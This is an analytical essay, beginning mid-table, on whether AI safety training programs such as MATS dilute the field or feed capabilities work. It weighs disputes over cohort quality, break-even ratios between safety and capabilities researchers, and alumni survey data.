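| Alumni at the companies move into capabilities work | Needs data | Most are still doing safety work there several years later |
| Their work speeds up AI | Needs data | The companies would have hired equally good people anyway |

The evidence is strongest for the first step, because Kidd confirms it himself. The claim about pay is also plausible, although not everyone takes the better offer. Marketplace gives the example of someone who turned down Amazon for a fellowship. But that person was deciding whether to enter the field, and a fellow who has finished a program and found no nonprofit job faces a harder choice.

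According to MATS's recruitment notice, 80 percent of alumni who finished before 2025 work on AI safety or security, which is some evidence against the later steps. If this is accurate, the invented physicist's move into capabilities work is not the usual outcome. But MATS was advertising for applicants, and its figure combines alumni at frontier companies, government bodies and nonprofits. Habryka would also count some of those safety jobs against the program, so he could accept the figure and still disagree with MATS about what it means.

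Comparing applicants just above and just below the admission cut-off would be more informative. If those admitted were much more likely to work at frontier companies a few years later, the program probably caused some of the difference. If both groups had joined the companies at the same rate, critics could no longer say that the program had supplied the companies. MATS and similar programs could start with their own application records, but they would also need to find out where rejected applicants now work.

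## The case that fast growth lowers quality

Fast growth could dilute the field even if every graduate of a training program went to a safety nonprofit. Critics think dilution is especially dangerous in AI safety because the field gets so little feedback from reality. For example, nobody can yet check whether a plan for controlling a superhuman AI would work. In *Parallelizing AI alignment research*, a memo on growing the field, Kidd (2023) similarly wrote that alignment research has little "ground truth" compared with most science. A field with so little feedback depends heavily on its members' judgment.

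### Four forms of dilution

Dilution can mean too many naive views, too much deference to mentors, weaker motivation, or more difficulty telling good researchers from bad ones. These problems have different causes, and fixing one can make another worse.

Naive views spread when newcomers arrive faster than experienced people can teach them. *Ideas for improving epistemics in AI safety outreach* describes the growth in university clubs, retreats and workshops in 2022 and 2023. Many of the organizers were not experts in AI safety or machine learning, and because they wanted people to contribute, they had less reason to worry about whether their arguments were solid.

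A commenter on Kidd's *AI safety undervalues founders* called the result an "Eternal September". The phrase comes from Usenet, an early internet discussion system. New students joined every September and took a while to learn the customs, but then wider internet access brought newcomers all year round. Suppose each experienced person can properly teach one newcomer a year. If a field has 100 experienced people and 300 newcomers arrive, 200 of the newcomers will learn mostly from one another, and some of them will teach the next year's intake.

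*Field-Building and Deep Models*, an early LessWrong dialogue between two invented characters, explains what newcomers might miss. Ben, who wants slow growth, says that people working on a new problem build up a chain of ten or more inferences that outsiders haven't followed. Founders make thousands of decisions based on that chain, so he thinks co-founders must share at least 90 percent of it. Albert, who wants fast growth, replies that top outside thinkers such as the computer scientist Stuart Russell can work out many of the key steps themselves. A reader suggested that people within an organization should think alike, but that organizations should differ widely.

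Kidd reached a similar position in his memo. He wanted many separate alignment teams working in parallel, but he thought each should stay small, because an organization that outgrows its research managers dilutes its vision. He said Redwood Research had shrunk partly because it couldn't train or hire more research managers. He accepts that a single organization can grow too fast, though he wants the field to grow much faster.

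Another concern is that a fellow who spends three months with an impressive researcher may adopt the researcher's opinions without examining them, and a field full of such people would repeat its leaders' mistakes. In *How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns* (2023), MATS said it told participants to "download but don't defer" to their mentors' views. One month into the in-person phase, each participant had to write a plan explaining how AI might cause a catastrophe and how their project would help. Several participants had switched mentors when their interests changed.

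One reader of that post noticed a tension between these two worries. Newcomers often have naive views because they learn from other inexperienced people instead of from experts, so they may defer too little. The reader thought the field needed more mentors who want to teach. Encouraging newcomers to think for themselves works best once they know enough, and a fast-growing program has less mentor time to teach them.

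As the field succeeds, it could attract people who are less motivated by its goals. When few people had heard of AI safety, hardly anyone joined for money or status. In 2023 MATS still recruited mainly by word of mouth and through safety and effective altruism networks, and it described its ideal applicant as strongly motivated to reduce catastrophic risk. That summer it also advertised on Twitter and on a popular YouTube channel about AI safety. It expected average applicant quality to fall somewhat, but had not yet seen a massive influx of applicants from those sources.

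Fourth, the people who choose fellows, award grants and hire may find it harder to judge applicants as more people try to impress them. This is Habryka's main worry.

### The 2022 memo and Kidd's answer

In *AI safety undervalues founders*, Kidd partly blames AI safety's slow growth on an influential 2022 memo whose writer opposed "mass movement building" because it would dilute the field. Kidd points out that frontier AI companies then grew two- to threefold a year, apparently without worrying about dilution.

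The comparison with the companies is weak. Habryka replied that the companies' growth had been bad for the world, so the safety field shouldn't copy it. Another commenter said that frontier companies can select people more easily because they need to care less whether a recruit shares their mission. Kidd answered that Anthropic, at least, prefers people who share its mission and has trouble finding them.

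Kidd responds more directly that the field can filter for quality. Funders can set high standards for research grants, and selective programs such as ARENA and MATS can turn away weak applicants who come through outreach. Forums can moderate poor posts or change how votes affect their visibility. If these filters fail, funders can slow growth by giving less money. Kidd also doubts that growth must lower average quality, because most smart people work outside AI safety. Even if it did, he expects the larger field would achieve more in total.

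Habryka thinks growth damages the field's ability to select people. He argues that rejected people who believe they deserve the field's resources may become adversaries, and that in the worst case organized groups will try to worsen the field's judgment so they can get in. He compares this to elite universities, where people who would not have met earlier admissions standards now push for lower standards and easier grades.

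Economists call a related problem adverse selection. Used-car buyers who can't tell good cars from bad ones offer a price based on average quality. Owners of good cars then refuse to sell, so average quality falls and buyers offer even less. Habryka thinks the same reasoning applies to grants and fellowships. If a program rewards signs of sincere concern about AI, people will learn to show those signs. Evaluators then trust the signs less, and sincere applicants must either work harder to prove themselves or go elsewhere.

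Kidd replied that MATS had raised its bar with every program for four years and that he felt little pressure from rejected applicants to lower it, though he said such pressure might come with time. This doesn't answer the whole objection, because applicants who have learned what the selectors want don't complain to them. The selectors could therefore be choosing worse people without feeling any pressure.

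One field-builder pointed out that investment banks, consulting firms and trading firms also attract many applicants who know how to impress, and still do fine. But those firms find out fairly quickly whether a recruit is any good, and he conceded that the AI safety field often doesn't. He thought the field might have to grow massively anyway and accept that some schemers would get in. The commenter who brought up Eternal September added that filtering takes money and skilled people's time, and that harsher filters miss more good candidates. Filtering MATS applicants also comes too late to help a talented student who has spent two years in a weak local group without good peers.

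### The dispute over MATS participants

Habryka was astonished when Kidd said that MATS kept raising its bar. He said it was very obvious to him that the median participant had got worse over the last few cohorts, and he had assumed that MATS knew this and accepted it as a tradeoff for larger cohorts. He claimed that half the participants couldn't really say why AI might be an existential risk by the end of a program. He thought recent participants might be better machine-learning researchers than those in the early cohorts, but were obviously worse contributors to the field.

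Kidd answered that mentor ratings, job placements and scores on CodeSignal, a standardized coding test, had consistently risen. From his own experience, he thought the claim about half the participants was wrong. He agreed that the average participant probably spent more time on experiments and less on reading about AI safety strategy than three years earlier, and he considered this a good thing. He thought the change Habryka had noticed was a shift from theoretical to empirical research.

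Kidd's and Habryka's evidence is therefore mostly about different things. Coding scores measure technical skill, and Habryka said he cared little about additional machine-learning skill. He took mentor ratings more seriously, but he and Kidd agreed that these increasingly reflected the same skill. Habryka's evidence is his impression of the participants he met, and he gave no count. Someone who cares about existential risk but finds Habryka intimidating might also explain themselves poorly to him.

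Another commenter offered a more innocent explanation for a decline in motivation. Early cohorts could draw on people who had been interested in AI safety for years and wanted something like a summer internship. Once those people had taken part, later, larger cohorts had to recruit others. If that is right, average motivation would fall even if every applicant were honest and MATS selected as well as before.

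### Why the falling acceptance rate settles little

MATS accepted 33 percent of applicants in summer 2022, its first program with open applications. By summer 2025 it accepted 4.3 percent of those who entered the first stage, or about 7 percent of those who completed every stage. Its acceptance rate for mentors fell from 100 percent in summer 2022 to 27 percent for the winter 2026 program.

Habryka said that his account predicted a falling acceptance rate, even though these figures look like good news for quality. A more attractive program draws more applicants who want the stipend, the credential or the job at the end, so selectors face more people trying to look like good candidates. A rising rate would have been evidence against his account because it would suggest that this pressure was easing. When someone else objected that the rate didn't refute the claim of falling quality, Kidd agreed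 that it wasn't meant to do so by itself.

Very different cohorts could have the same rates, as an invented example shows. In the first year 100 people apply, 40 of them strong. Selection passes 80 percent of the strong applicants and 10 percent of the others, leaving 32 strong people and 6 weaker ones. The program admits 33 of these 38 at random, a third of all applicants, and about 28 of the 33 are strong.

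Three years later 2,000 people apply, but only 100 of them are strong. The selection process works as well as before, so it passes 80 strong people and 190 others. The program admits 86 of them, or 4.3 percent of applicants, and only about 25 of the 86 are strong. Dilution causes this drop without any deception by applicants. If weaker applicants have also learned what selectors look for, so that 20 percent of them now pass, adverse selection lowers the number of strong people further, to about 15.

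Now suppose the program has improved its process and passes only 1 percent of the weaker applicants. About 69 of the 86 are then strong, nearly two and a half times as many as in the first year. The acceptance rate is still 4.3 percent. It can't distinguish these cases because it measures only how many people applied for each place, while a cohort's quality depends on who applied and how well the program could tell strong applicants from weaker ones.

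Kidd also compared MATS with SPAR, a remote, part-time program without stipends that had accepted about 300 people in its latest round, roughly three times as many as MATS. He would bet that the average SPAR participant has much less research impact than the average MATS participant. Habryka did not dispute this. He had never claimed that MATS would do better by admitting everyone, and a selection process can get worse while still being far better than none.

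### Lermen's two cohorts and the tests he proposed

Simon Lermen attended both the fourth and eighth MATS programs. In the discussion under *AI safety undervalues founders*, he wrote that he met excellent people in the eighth but guessed that quality had gone down slightly. A few people in the fourth had impressed him a great deal, and he saw less of that in the eighth. He also wrote that the fourth had more "very incompetent" people.

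Lermen thought Habryka's claim about existential risk was partly right. Some people in the eighth cohort seemed never to have thought about it, though he believed most were very concerned. In his poll about a new book by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a significant minority appeared to have preordered it. This is some evidence of serious interest in the risk, but people can understand the arguments without buying the book. Lermen also recalled that the fourth cohort had to take an online course on AI safety fundamentals before the program, but the eighth did not.

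Lermen wanted MATS to select for something besides academic record, coding and machine-learning experience. His most specific proposal was a test on basic questions about alignment, taken without internet access or a language model. An applicant might have to explain why a system trained by reinforcement learning could come to seek power, or why training might give an AI strange preferences that nobody predicted. He also wanted MATS to say bluntly on its website that AI could kill everyone, which might put off people who only wanted a good line on their CV.

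A reader disagreed with him, arguing that the field had changed. Early on it needed people who could weigh competing alignment strategies, but now most senior researchers have more good ideas than they can carry out, and alignment research requires increasingly complicated training setups. In the reader's view, the field is therefore short of people who can carry out this work, and someone can build excellent tools for alignment researchers without believing that AI might end humanity.

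Several people disputed this. One said the shortage of execution isn't new, because senior researchers have had more ideas than time for years. This critic recalled that a third to a half of the projects in the fifth MATS program were in interpretability, and thought the field would now be meaningfully worse off if MATS had kept sending strong engineers into that area who couldn't judge how useful it was. MATS later moved away from interpretability, which raised the critic's opinion of the program.

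Another critic argued that people who don't care about the risk will usually find more money and more interesting problems in building powerful AI than in building tools for alignment. An early-career program can't control what its alumni do later, so its best way to influence them is to choose people with the right motives. The defender of execution answered that curiosity or professional pride can also motivate people, but came to agree that mentors tend to pick whoever will finish their current project. A program with so many applicants could probably choose people who are more committed without losing much technical skill.

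The defender also thought Lermen's questions would be easy to game, and he was probably right, since anyone can learn good answers to published questions in an afternoon. The questions would still screen out applicants who have never thought about the subject, which might be enough to change a cohort that includes many such people. They would do little to stop determined imitators, whom Habryka worries about most.

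### Richard Ngo's complaint about shallow projects

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who has mentored MATS fellows, was unhappy with the program for a different reason. He said in the same discussion that he wasn't convinced technical researchers should be judged by whether they care about existential risk. He would rather find people who want to understand very deeply how intelligence works, and few MATS participants gave him that impression. A large majority of the projects at the latest poster session seemed fairly shallow to him.

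Ngo blamed the incentives as well as the selection. Three months is very little time for deep work, and even if a mentor wants a fellow to spend that time thinking, the fellow's career will benefit more from a project that other people can easily assess. Ngo had spent most of a 2017 internship with the researcher Owain Evans just thinking about AI safety. The internship produced some blog posts and nothing that would impress an employer, but he thought it had nudged him towards deeper thinking afterwards. For his most recent group at MATS, he chose people who seemed happy to work the same way.

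A test like Lermen's wouldn't fix this, because someone could explain the dangers of AI perfectly and still choose a safe, publishable project. Habryka replied that he could get quite excited about a program devoted to ambitious work on the nature of intelligence. One applicant with no coding skills or doctorate wrote that it had been incredibly difficult to find mentors open to that kind of thinking, and that most seemed to want help testing specific hypotheses.

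### How an average can rise while exceptional people become rarer

Lermen's memories suggest that both sides could be right about MATS. If later cohorts contain fewer very weak participants and fewer exceptional ones, test scores and average ratings can rise even as the program loses the people who would have changed the field. One reader found this quite plausible, though he called it mostly armchair reasoning. Early participants were drawn to an obscure subject, which might select for unusual people of very uneven ability, while selecting for coding skill would bring in people of more consistent ability.

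In this invented example, mentors rate each participant out of 10. An exceptional participant gets a 10 and later produces 100 units of useful research. A solid one gets a 5 or 6 and produces 5 units, while a weak one gets a 2 and produces nothing.

| | Early cohort | Later cohort of the same size | Later cohort three times the size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 30 | 30 | 90 |
| Exceptional | 6 | 3 | 9 |
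| Solid | 12, rated 5 | 27, rated 6 | 81, rated 6 |
| Weak | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Average rating | 4.8 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Units of research | 660 | 435 | 1,305 |

The later cohort of 30 has better average and median ratings, but produces a third less research because it has half as many exceptional people. Ratings alone would make the program appear to have improved.

The last column is close to Kidd's position. He said the share of MATS participants with a strong bent for theory seemed to have fallen, but their number had generally risen as the program grew. If so, growth has not reduced the number of top people in the field, at least among theorists.

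That conclusion assumes that the other 81 people do no harm. They may take mentors' time that the nine would have used better, or make the nine harder for employers to spot. The commenter who worried about filtering also suspected that the best people are drawn more to a high concentration of talent than to a large field. If so, a cohort of 90 might attract fewer than nine of them. But exceptional researchers need solid ones to help carry out their ideas. In his 2023 memo, Kidd argued that the field could draw these solid researchers from a larger pool because they didn't need to share its values as closely as the people leading the research do.

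### What data would decide the matter

MATS probably already has some of the data needed to test Habryka's claim. He asked whether it had each mentor's ratings over time. If mentors who took part in both 2022 and 2025 rated their later fellows higher, that would support Kidd. If the average rose only because new mentors wanted different skills, Habryka's explanation would be more plausible. Mentors' standards may also change, so the fairest test would have them rate anonymous work from several cohorts side by side.

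Lermen's claim that half the participants can't explain the risk is easier to check. MATS could put his questions to a whole cohort, without warning, at the start and end of a program and have outsiders grade the answers. This would show how much current participants understand, but not whether they understand less than earlier cohorts did, because nobody can now test those people as they were in 2022. Repeating the test every year would show the trend from here on.

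Testing whether exceptional people are becoming rarer would require following each cohort for the same length of time, perhaps three years, and counting those who go on to lead a research agenda or do work that many others build on. Kidd suggested a long-term study comparing the outcomes of several training programs. Such a study should report the best results as well as the averages, both divided by the mentor time each program used.

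Ordinary dilution and adverse selection would have different effects on how well admission scores predict later success. If the pool contains fewer strong people, the scores should predict success about as well as they used to. If applicants are learning to imitate what selectors want, the scores should become worse predictors each year. To test this, MATS would need data on some applicants it rejected, because comparing only those who passed the same high bar would reveal little.

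Kidd and Habryka would have to agree on a measure of success before anyone collected the data. Kidd would count as a success a fellow who runs excellent experiments but never reads about strategy, while Habryka would probably say that MATS had chosen the wrong person.

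## How to weigh safety gains against capabilities spillover

Even if Kidd and Habryka agreed on which fellows count as successes, they would still have to decide how many successes make up for one fellow who goes on to build more powerful AI. The break-even ratio expresses this tradeoff as the number of added capabilities researchers whose harm would cancel the benefit of one added safety researcher.

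If a program adds S safety researchers and C capabilities researchers, and the break-even ratio is k, each added capabilities researcher cancels 1/k of a safety researcher. The program's net effect, counted in safety researchers, is then S − C/k. When S is above zero, the net effect is positive if C/S is below k. For example, C/S is 2 for a program that adds 10 safety researchers and 20 capabilities researchers. Someone who sets k at 5 would count that program as a net gain of six safety researchers, while someone who sets k at 1 would count it as a net loss of ten.

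The value of k depends on how much a typical safety researcher reduces the risk from AI, how much a typical capabilities researcher speeds AI up, and how much damage the extra speed does. Two people who agree about the dangers of faster AI can therefore still choose very different values. One commenter on Bergal's essay thinks that research accounts for little of the field's benefit. Anyone who agrees should choose a low k and tolerate little spillover from research fellowships.

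### The values people at MATS have given

In *How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns*, Kidd wrote that one more median MATS participant working on safety would offset 5 to 10 more median capabilities researchers. He explained briefly that most capabilities researchers do pointless work, such as image generation, and that safety has more easy problems left to solve. He also thought it very unlikely that a cohort would produce even one to five capabilities researchers. By his ratio, the harm from five would offset the benefit of at most one safety researcher.

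In the 2026 discussion under *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, a commenter who called MATS participants "our alumni" put the break-even ratio closer to 100, but added that 10 wasn't crazy. The commenter didn't explain why their figure was 10 to 20 times Kidd's earlier one.

These numbers are judgments, since nobody has measured how much risk one safety researcher removes or one capabilities researcher adds, and people who run a fellowship have an interest in believing that k is high. Kidd's remark about image generation also describes machine learning as a whole better than it describes the jobs MATS alumni are likely to take. A fellow who leaves safety for a frontier company's training team probably speeds up dangerous systems more than the median capabilities researcher does. If the effect is ten times as large, a k of 10 for median researchers becomes a k of 1 for such fellows.

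Another commenter on Bergal's essay pointed to an effect that could raise k. Capabilities researchers who have been through a safety program may be more likely to change course when they see evidence of danger. They may also misuse the technical insights they learned there. The commenter guessed that the good effect was probably larger, but offered no evidence.

### An example with 100 fellows

Suppose 100 people finish a fellowship, and a few years later 72 work on safety, 9 on capabilities and 19 on something else. The 72 and 9 match the eight-to-one ratio for MATS alumni in the 2026 reply. All other inputs are invented. The table shows how the result depends on what these 100 people would have done without the program.

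| Without the program | S | C | C/S | Net effect at k = 5 | Net effect at k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody does either kind of work | 72 | 9 | 0.125 | +70.2 | +71.9 |
| 60 do safety work, 2 capabilities | 12 | 7 | 0.58 | +10.6 | +11.9 |
| 71 do safety work, 2 capabilities | 1 | 7 | 7 | −0.4 | +0.9 |
| 60 do safety work, 20 capabilities | 12 | −11 | Below zero | +14.2 | +12.1 |

If we count only alumni jobs, k must exceed 0.125. But if 60 fellows would have done safety work anyway and 2 would have done capabilities work, the program added 12 safety researchers and 7 capabilities researchers, and k must exceed about 0.58. That threshold is nearly five times as high, but still far below any value that people at MATS have suggested.

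At those values, the program risks doing net harm only if it adds almost no safety researchers. If 71 of the 72 would have entered the field anyway, the one added safety researcher must offset seven capabilities researchers. The program is then harmful at Kidd's lower figure of 5 and slightly beneficial at his upper figure of 10. Programs that admit people already committed to safety can therefore report excellent job placements while adding few safety researchers to offset even a small spillover.

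A program that takes people out of capabilities work is beneficial at any positive k. Kidd believed in 2023 that most MATS participants would have ended up working in AI or machine learning regardless. The median participant was a master's or doctoral student in machine learning, computer science, mathematics or physics, and only 10 percent were undergraduates. This supports the table's last row if many participants would otherwise have built frontier models, but some might have worked on other kinds of AI, such as medical imaging.

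The count also depends on which jobs people accept as safety work, especially at AI companies. If half of the 72 safety jobs are really capabilities jobs, 36 fellows work on safety and 45 on capabilities. If the same is true of the 60 who would have had such jobs anyway, the program added 6 safety researchers and 13 capabilities researchers, and k must exceed about 2.2 for the program to help on balance. Someone with a k of 5 would still support the program, but someone with a k of 2 would not. The calculation also counts every alumnus as an extra worker, although an employer might otherwise have hired a similar person.

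### Whether a better ratio makes AI safer

A commenter on Bergal's essay defended MATS with a simpler calculation. Suppose there are 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, and MATS adds 500 people to each group. The ratio of capabilities to safety researchers falls from 10:1 to 7:1, which the commenter called much better. The commenter made the numbers up, but 80,000 Hours gives estimates of similar size. The even split was meant to be very pessimistic about MATS.

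The argument works if powerful AI arrives once developers have done a fixed amount of capabilities work, and if the outcome depends on how much safety work people have finished by then. Under these assumptions, doubling the number of capabilities researchers would halve the time available and so halve the safety work, and doubling the number of safety researchers would exactly make up for it. Only the ratio between the two groups matters, so the break-even ratio is the current one, 10 capabilities researchers per safety researcher. The 500 added safety researchers could make up for 5,000 added capabilities researchers, since 15,000 to 1,500 is still 10 to 1.

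The same reasoning can produce a k of 100. Capabilities research also needs computing power, so extra staff may speed it up much less than proportionally. If 10 percent more capabilities researchers sped up progress by only 1 percent, the 500 safety researchers could offset far more of them, and k would be about 100. The 2026 reply did not derive its two values this way, but someone reasonably could.

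But the ratio is a poor guide if the danger comes from how soon powerful AI arrives. Suppose powerful AI is two years away and progress depends only on headcount. With 500 more capabilities researchers, it would arrive about five weeks sooner. Safety researchers would still get 43 percent more work done before then, because there would be 50 percent more of them. That is an excellent trade if safety mainly needs more research, but a bad one if it mainly needs time for governments to pass laws or companies to secure their systems, because 500 extra safety researchers can't restore the lost five weeks. If only speed matters, k is zero and any added capabilities researcher makes the program harmful.

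Research may also take a minimum amount of time. In one toy model from debates about alignment, some parts of the problem need 25 years of work however many people join in, and powerful AI is 26 years away. The commenter's 500 extra capabilities researchers, a 5 percent increase, would bring its arrival forward to about 24.8 years, before the alignment work was done. If the extra researchers had only a tenth of that effect, AI would arrive in about 25.9 years, after the work was done.

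k therefore depends on how much of safety research people can do in parallel, and Kidd's estimate assumes they can do nearly all of it that way. In *All of Ryan Kidd's Comments + Replies*, he compared aligning transformative AI with the Apollo program, which he put at 90,000 engineers and scientists working for nine years, or 810,000 person-years. He assumed that AI assistants would make each safety researcher 30 times as productive and that the field would have about three years to use them. Those inputs imply that the field needs 9,000 researchers, many times the number who work on alignment now, and that each added researcher is therefore highly valuable.

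Buck Shlegeris replied that the calculation was "a bit too wacky to be that informative". He thought some of its forecasts were inconsistent with each other, and he found it odd to use Apollo as a guide to the work required. Garrett Baker argued that adding people can't speed up research steps that must be done in order, so a calculation that ignores those steps will always conclude that the field has too few people. He accepted that the field might still need many people, but thought it might have to give up some growth to attract researchers who are better at sequential work.

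### What the published models leave out

The most detailed published model of these programs, in *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* (July 2023), doesn't include k. The paper presents estimates made for the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, and measures benefits in quality-adjusted research years. One such year is a year of full-time work, done now and at peak productivity, by a machine learning research scientist of average ability on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness. Adversarial robustness means making AI models resist inputs designed to fool them.

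The modelers gave an hour of a professor's time ten times the weight of an hour of a scientist's, and an hour of an engineer's or doctoral student's time a tenth the weight. They also weighted research topics by relevance to safety, reduced the value of research by 20 percent for each year of delay, and allowed for people leaving AI. A program's benefit is the research years its participants produce with it minus those they would produce without it.

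In the post's simple example, a $200,000 program supports ten undergraduates, each with a 2 percent chance of becoming a research scientist. A student who does would work in research from year 2 to year 60, so the expected gain is 0.02 × 58, or 1.16 research years per student and 11.6 for the group. Without the program, the students would work on topics irrelevant to safety, which count as zero, so the program produces 58 expected research years per million dollars.

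The full estimates covered four real or representative programs and two ways of paying researchers directly. The Atlas Fellowship was a ten-day program for high school students, and MLSS was a summer course in machine-learning safety for undergraduates.

| Program | Cost | Quality-adjusted research years | Research years per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |
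| MLSS | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| University student group | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| Undergraduate research stipends | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| One scientist for a year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| One doctoral student for five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |

The modelers called their inputs first-pass guesses and warned against treating the results as final. They hadn't been able to discuss the Atlas figures with its key organizers, who were too busy. The estimates also depend heavily on some of the modelers' choices. The figure for undergraduate stipends fell from 18,000 research years per million dollars to 340 after they adjusted for productivity, people leaving AI and delay. Switching between two plausible views about which research topics matter could change a program's estimated impact a thousandfold.

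Scoring the work participants do instead of safety research at zero is generous, because some of it could be harmful. Suppose the simple program also gave each student an extra 2 percent chance of becoming a capabilities scientist, a figure invented for illustration. The benefit would fall from 11.6 research years to 10.4 with k at 10, and would disappear with k at 1. Counting effects on capabilities work could also raise a program's estimated benefit, if the program drew students away from that work.

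Even a model that includes k would need to specify the kind of safety research, because a single k for a whole fellowship averages over very different projects. The modelers rated work on trojans (hidden triggers that make a model misbehave) as ten times as relevant as work on adversarial robustness. Someone who shares that rating and thinks 10 capabilities researchers offset one person working on robustness should think it takes 100 to offset one working on trojans.

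In 2026 a first-year student at the University of Pennsylvania published a calculator that estimates the value of one more early-career safety researcher. The student assumed that each doubling of safety research cuts the risk of catastrophe by 5 percent, and that 30 percent of the new researcher's contribution would not have happened otherwise. Under these assumptions, the student would have to give about $5 million a year to highly effective global health charities to do as much good.

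That figure deserves little weight. A member of Samotsvety, a forecasting group, pointed out that the calculator listed the group's estimate of the chance of AI catastrophe as 0.75 percent, when its published estimate was 25 percent. The student couldn't say where the lower number had come from and now endorses the post only as a demonstration of what skeptical assumptions imply. A commenter thought the biggest omission was the chance that safety research does harm, because much of it had made AI easier to sell. The student suggested assuming a 10 percent chance that each doubling of research raises risk by as much as it would otherwise lower it. That assumption reduces the expected benefit by only a fifth. At the same 10 percent probability, the expected benefit would fall to zero if the harm were nine times as large as the benefit, and the student had no evidence about the size of the harm.

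### When a few people account for most of the effect

The break-even ratio counts people, which works badly if a few of them do most of the good or harm. Kidd compared the median safety researcher with the median capabilities researcher, but a program's total effect depends on the average, which can be far above the median when a few people are exceptional.

In a hypothetical group of ten capabilities researchers, nine each do one unit of harm and one does 91, so the median is 1 and the average is 10. If every safety researcher does 10 units of good, one of them offsets ten median capabilities researchers but only one average one, so the true break-even ratio is 1. If safety research is equally skewed, with a median of 10, the average safety researcher does 100 units of good and the ratio returns to 10. This matters more given Kidd's remark about image generation, which implies that a minority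 of capabilities researchers do most of the harm.

Academic research output is uneven, though less so than in this example. According to figures published in 1989, about a fifth of tenured staff at Norwegian universities produced half of the output, and the less productive half produced about 15 percent. The average person in the top fifth produced about eight times as much as the average person in the bottom half. These figures measure only the quantity of research, and its importance could be even more uneven.

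The Center for AI Safety's modelers thought researchers' ability might reasonably vary by several orders of magnitude when judged afterwards from their publications, but they were much less confident that anyone could identify the best people in advance. They assumed that most student participants were close to the machine-learning average in ability, and that the scientist and doctoral student in the direct-funding comparison were ten times as able as average. If a student program could pick people equally well, its estimated benefit would be about ten times as large.

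A single person can also reverse the result of the earlier example with 100 fellows. That program added 12 safety researchers and 7 capabilities researchers, for a C/S of 0.58. If one of the 12 founds an organization that does as much good as 30 typical researchers, C/S falls to about 0.17. If instead one of the 7 discovers a training method that does as much harm as 50 typical capabilities researchers, C/S rises to about 4.7, just below Kidd's lower value for k.

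Headcounts are even less useful for outreach. Bergal says that most people who produce books, videos and blogs should expect little reach, while the most successful content has been extremely influential. Studying an outreach program's typical reader would reveal almost nothing about the program's effect, since a few unusual readers might account for nearly all of it.

Funding many programs reduces the risk from ordinary bad luck, but it helps less when a few outcomes dominate. A grantmaker at the Long-Term Future Fund, which has supported many individual safety researchers, compared grants to coin flips that slightly favor the funder, who should come out ahead over enough independent flips. But one unexpectedly bad grant could wipe out the gains from all the good ones, and grants that rest on the same theory can fail together. If field-building speeds up AI more than it improves safety,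 for example, nearly every field-building grant would rest on the same mistake. The grantmaker doubted that anyone could be more than about 60 or 70 percent sure that a given action would turn out well for the long-term future.

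## Where program alumni end up

MATS has published more than most programs about where its alumni work, but estimates of the ratio of alumni in safety jobs to those in capabilities jobs range from 8 to 1 up to 35 to 1. Much of the difference probably comes from who answered a survey, when they answered, and how they described their own work.

### MATS's 2024 survey

In early to mid-2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programs, which ran from the winter of 2021–22 to the summer of 2023. It got 72 replies, a 46 percent response rate. Of the respondents, 49 percent (35 people) were working or interning on AI alignment or control, 29 percent (21 people) were doing alignment research independently, and 1.4 percent (one person) worked on capabilities.

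Roughly 15 respondents fell outside these categories. MATS's alumni examples include a postdoctoral researcher who worked on unrelated topics and thought about alignment in their spare time. MATS combines the first two groups to get 78 percent in alignment work.

The independent researchers in that 78 percent are less secure than the rest. "Independent" can describe someone with a two-year grant or someone filling time between job applications. One respondent had applied for safety positions for years and found living on short-term grants too stressful, and another called independent research grueling and lonely. When MATS asked what help alumni could use, 39 percent said job recommendations.

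Since MATS, 54 percent of the 72 respondents had applied for a job and got past the first round of interviews. Of those who gave details, 64 percent had accepted an offer. That is at most about 25 people, so many respondents were still studying, living on grants or working in jobs they had found some other way.

The survey also can't show how many alumni worked at frontier companies. In reply to a reader's question, MATS said that safety staff at those companies had generally chosen the alignment category, though some had also selected capabilities. One respondent was about to pause a doctorate to join Evan Hubinger's team at Anthropic. They hoped to do useful alignment research, and also mentioned savings, career capital and engineering experience at a frontier company.

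### Three people in capabilities work

MATS first reported the share of alumni working on capabilities as 7 percent. Five alumni had said they worked on capabilities, but two of them had not completed a program before the winter of 2023–24, so they fell outside the group MATS was studying. Another two first completed the survey in September 2024, after MATS had collected the data for its statistics, which left one alumnus working on capabilities.

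Adding the two late respondents would give 3 out of 74, or 4.1 percent. MATS thought this figure would misrepresent the group, because several other alumni had also answered in September or later and adding only those who worked on capabilities would be wrong. That objection is fair, but both corrections lowered the published share, and in a sample this small a few replies can multiply it by five.

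MATS listed all three jobs anyway. One person described theirs as "Alignment and pretraining at Anthropic", and another was on Anthropic's pretraining team. Pretraining, the stage at which a company trains a new model on enormous amounts of data, supplies much of the model's general ability, so these two jobs are close to critics' central worry. The third person worked on "AI safety-boosting startups" at an incubator, which many people would count as safety work.

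Respondents classified their own work, and they may not have drawn the line between alignment and capabilities in the same place. The respondent at the incubator (a founder-in-training or an employee; the answer doesn't make clear which) chose capabilities for work meant to improve safety. Someone on a safety team whose methods also make a model more useful could have chosen alignment.

### The alumni who did not answer

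A response rate of 46 percent implies that MATS had about 156 alumni from those programs, about 84 of whom didn't answer in time. The survey would understate the share of alumni working on capabilities if those who had left safety were less willing to answer. They might find the questions irrelevant, or feel awkward telling an AI safety program that they now build more powerful models. One respondent said that MATS had left them feeling out of place in the community and had slowed their involvement. Others who felt that way may have ignored the email.

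The bias could also run the other way. People without jobs may not want to report that either, while a well-paid engineer at Anthropic whose friends also work there has little reason to be embarrassed. But two of the 84 reported in September that they had worked on capabilities, so the true number for the whole group was at least 3 out of 156, or 1.9 percent, which is higher than the published share.

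The table shows how the overall share changes with the number of non-respondents in capabilities work. Apart from the two known cases, the numbers are hypothetical.

| Non-respondents in capabilities work | Share of the 84 | Total among all 156 alumni | Overall share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (about the same rate as respondents) | 1.2% | 2 | 1.3% |
| 2 (the known cases) | 2.4% | 3 | 1.9% |
| 4 | 5% | 5 | 3.2% |
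| 8 | 10% | 9 | 5.8% |
| 17 | 20% | 18 | 11.5% |

If a fifth of the non-respondents worked on capabilities, the overall share would be eight times the published share. The survey data don't rule this out, but non-respondents would have to be about 14 times as likely as respondents to work on capabilities.

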